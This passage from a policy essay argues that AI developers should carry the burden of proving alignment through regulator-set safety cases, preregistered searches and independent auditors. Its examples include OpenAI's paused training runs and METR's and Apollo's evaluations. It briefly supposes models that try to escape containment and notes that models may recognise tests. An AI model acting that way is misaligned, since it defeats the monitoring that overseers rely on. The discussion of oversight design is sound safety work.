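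The result depends on the 5% starting figure. A developer that persuaded the regulator to start from 1% could skip the search, so someone other than the developer should set the figure. The limit matters just as much, because requiring certainty would ban every powerful model and a loose limit would make the safety case a formality. As under REACH's "no data, no market" rule, the developer has a reason to supply the evidence the regulator demands, but little reason to supply more.

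OpenAI has already imposed a version of this burden on itself. In August 2026 it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. The run was delayed because OpenAI lacked enough evidence of safety, whether or not it had found anything wrong with the model. OpenAI restarted the run on August 28 after deciding for itself that it had enough evidence.

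In late September, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases covering reinforcement learning. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists measures such as reviewing training data, tracking whether models recognise tests, monitoring agents live and keeping records of their work that nobody can alter. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines don't cover models in use, inside or outside the company.

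They also call for written dissents and for approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz praised the list but wanted the board and technical staff to have a say too. He also wanted OpenAI to count a model's attempt at misconduct as an incident even if safeguards stopped it. Otherwise, a company with good containment could record few incidents while its models kept trying to escape.

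By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases, but the bodies it named to review or oversee its decisions were its own advisory group and a committee of its foundation's board. So the people who judge whether the evidence is enough still belong to the organisation that wants to proceed.

On November 30, OpenAI proposed that all developers show they have sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, starting with proof that they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI would set the thresholds for this requirement partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Like other capability triggers, these thresholds would apply even to developers that don't look for misalignment. But OpenAI did not specify how anyone would enforce the limits, and outsiders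 cannot verify the perplexity figures it has published, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out.

### Easy tests and missing results

A developer that must prove safety will prefer tests that its model is likely to pass, and passing them may mean little. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some staff access to a model built for long tasks. The model failed in new ways that the existing tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access until it had built better tests and monitoring.

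Selective reporting makes the problem much worse. Suppose a safety case requires three clean tests, each of which catches a misaligned model 60% of the time, independently of the others, and never flags an aligned one.

| What the developer does | Chance that a misaligned model gets through | Chance of misalignment after approval, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Runs three tests and reports all of them | 6% | 0.3% |
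| Runs ten tests and reports three clean ones | 83% | 4.2% |

The two safety cases would look identical. A regulator who believed the second developer had run only three tests would underestimate the danger by a factor of more than twelve. A developer therefore has to disclose in its safety case every search of the model, including those it abandoned, and why it stopped each one.

Preregistration would make omissions easier to spot. Before starting a search, the developer would send the regulator a dated plan that named the model version, the methods, the number of transcripts and features to examine, the readings that would count as suspicious, and the conditions for stopping. Medical researchers register trials in advance for much the same reason. If the developer Birch had registered the follow-up that its manager cancelled, the regulator would have expected a result and could have asked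 why none arrived.

A developer could cheat by running the tests privately and then registering only the ones its model had passed. Auditors with access to computing records might catch this. The developer could also register a weak plan and follow it, so the regulator must be able to reject a plan before the search begins.

Interpretability research is also exploratory, and a researcher may find the most important clue while looking for something else. A rigid plan would discourage her from following that clue, so she should be free to depart from the plan as long as she records what she did and why. But if every casual experiment went into a public file, researchers might run fewer of them, which would again mean less searching for misalignment. Developers could keep a confidential log for the auditor, publish only a summary, and disclose everything to the regulator for any model they wanted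 to release.

### Cost, secrecy and scarce experts

Outside searches are expensive but can be worth the cost. In the earlier example, the developer's $30 million search caught 60% of misaligned models. A second search of the same quality, with errors independent of the first, would catch 60% of the misaligned models the first one missed. On the earlier figures, the extra findings would benefit society by about $96 million on average, more than three times the cost of the second search. The benefit would be far smaller if the outsiders used the same tools and made the same mistakes as the developer. METR's investigation was much cheaper, using about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI.

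Secrecy is a legitimate concern, since an evaluator who leaked a training method could do a developer great damage, but it can also be an excuse for withholding information. OpenAI, citing intellectual property, let METR quote only thirty unedited passages of the agents' reasoning, though METR's private report contained more than a hundred. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few auditors see the most sensitive material on site under strict confidentiality. The public would still have to trust those auditors but would no longer rely entirely on the developer.

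The shortage of experts is harder to solve. Gujarat had 42 audit firms for a few hundred factories in the first year. Only a handful of organisations can examine the most advanced AI models, and even fewer specialise in interpretability, so random assignment would sometimes send one without the right expertise. A regulator could instead choose a suitable team and pay it from a levy on all developers, so that the developer being examined would not control the choice or the fee. Public funding for training and better automated tools would gradually ease the shortage, though METR's trouble with its AI agents suggests that experts will have to check the tools' work for some time.

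Evaluators would still depend on developers for access, and this is the problem a safety case could help with most. At present, a developer that refuses to show an evaluator something risks criticism but can still proceed. If the regulator treated each refusal as missing evidence, the developer would have to fill the gap before releasing the model or continuing training. Apollo's right to describe what it could not examine would then matter much more, because the developer would need Apollo to have seen enough.
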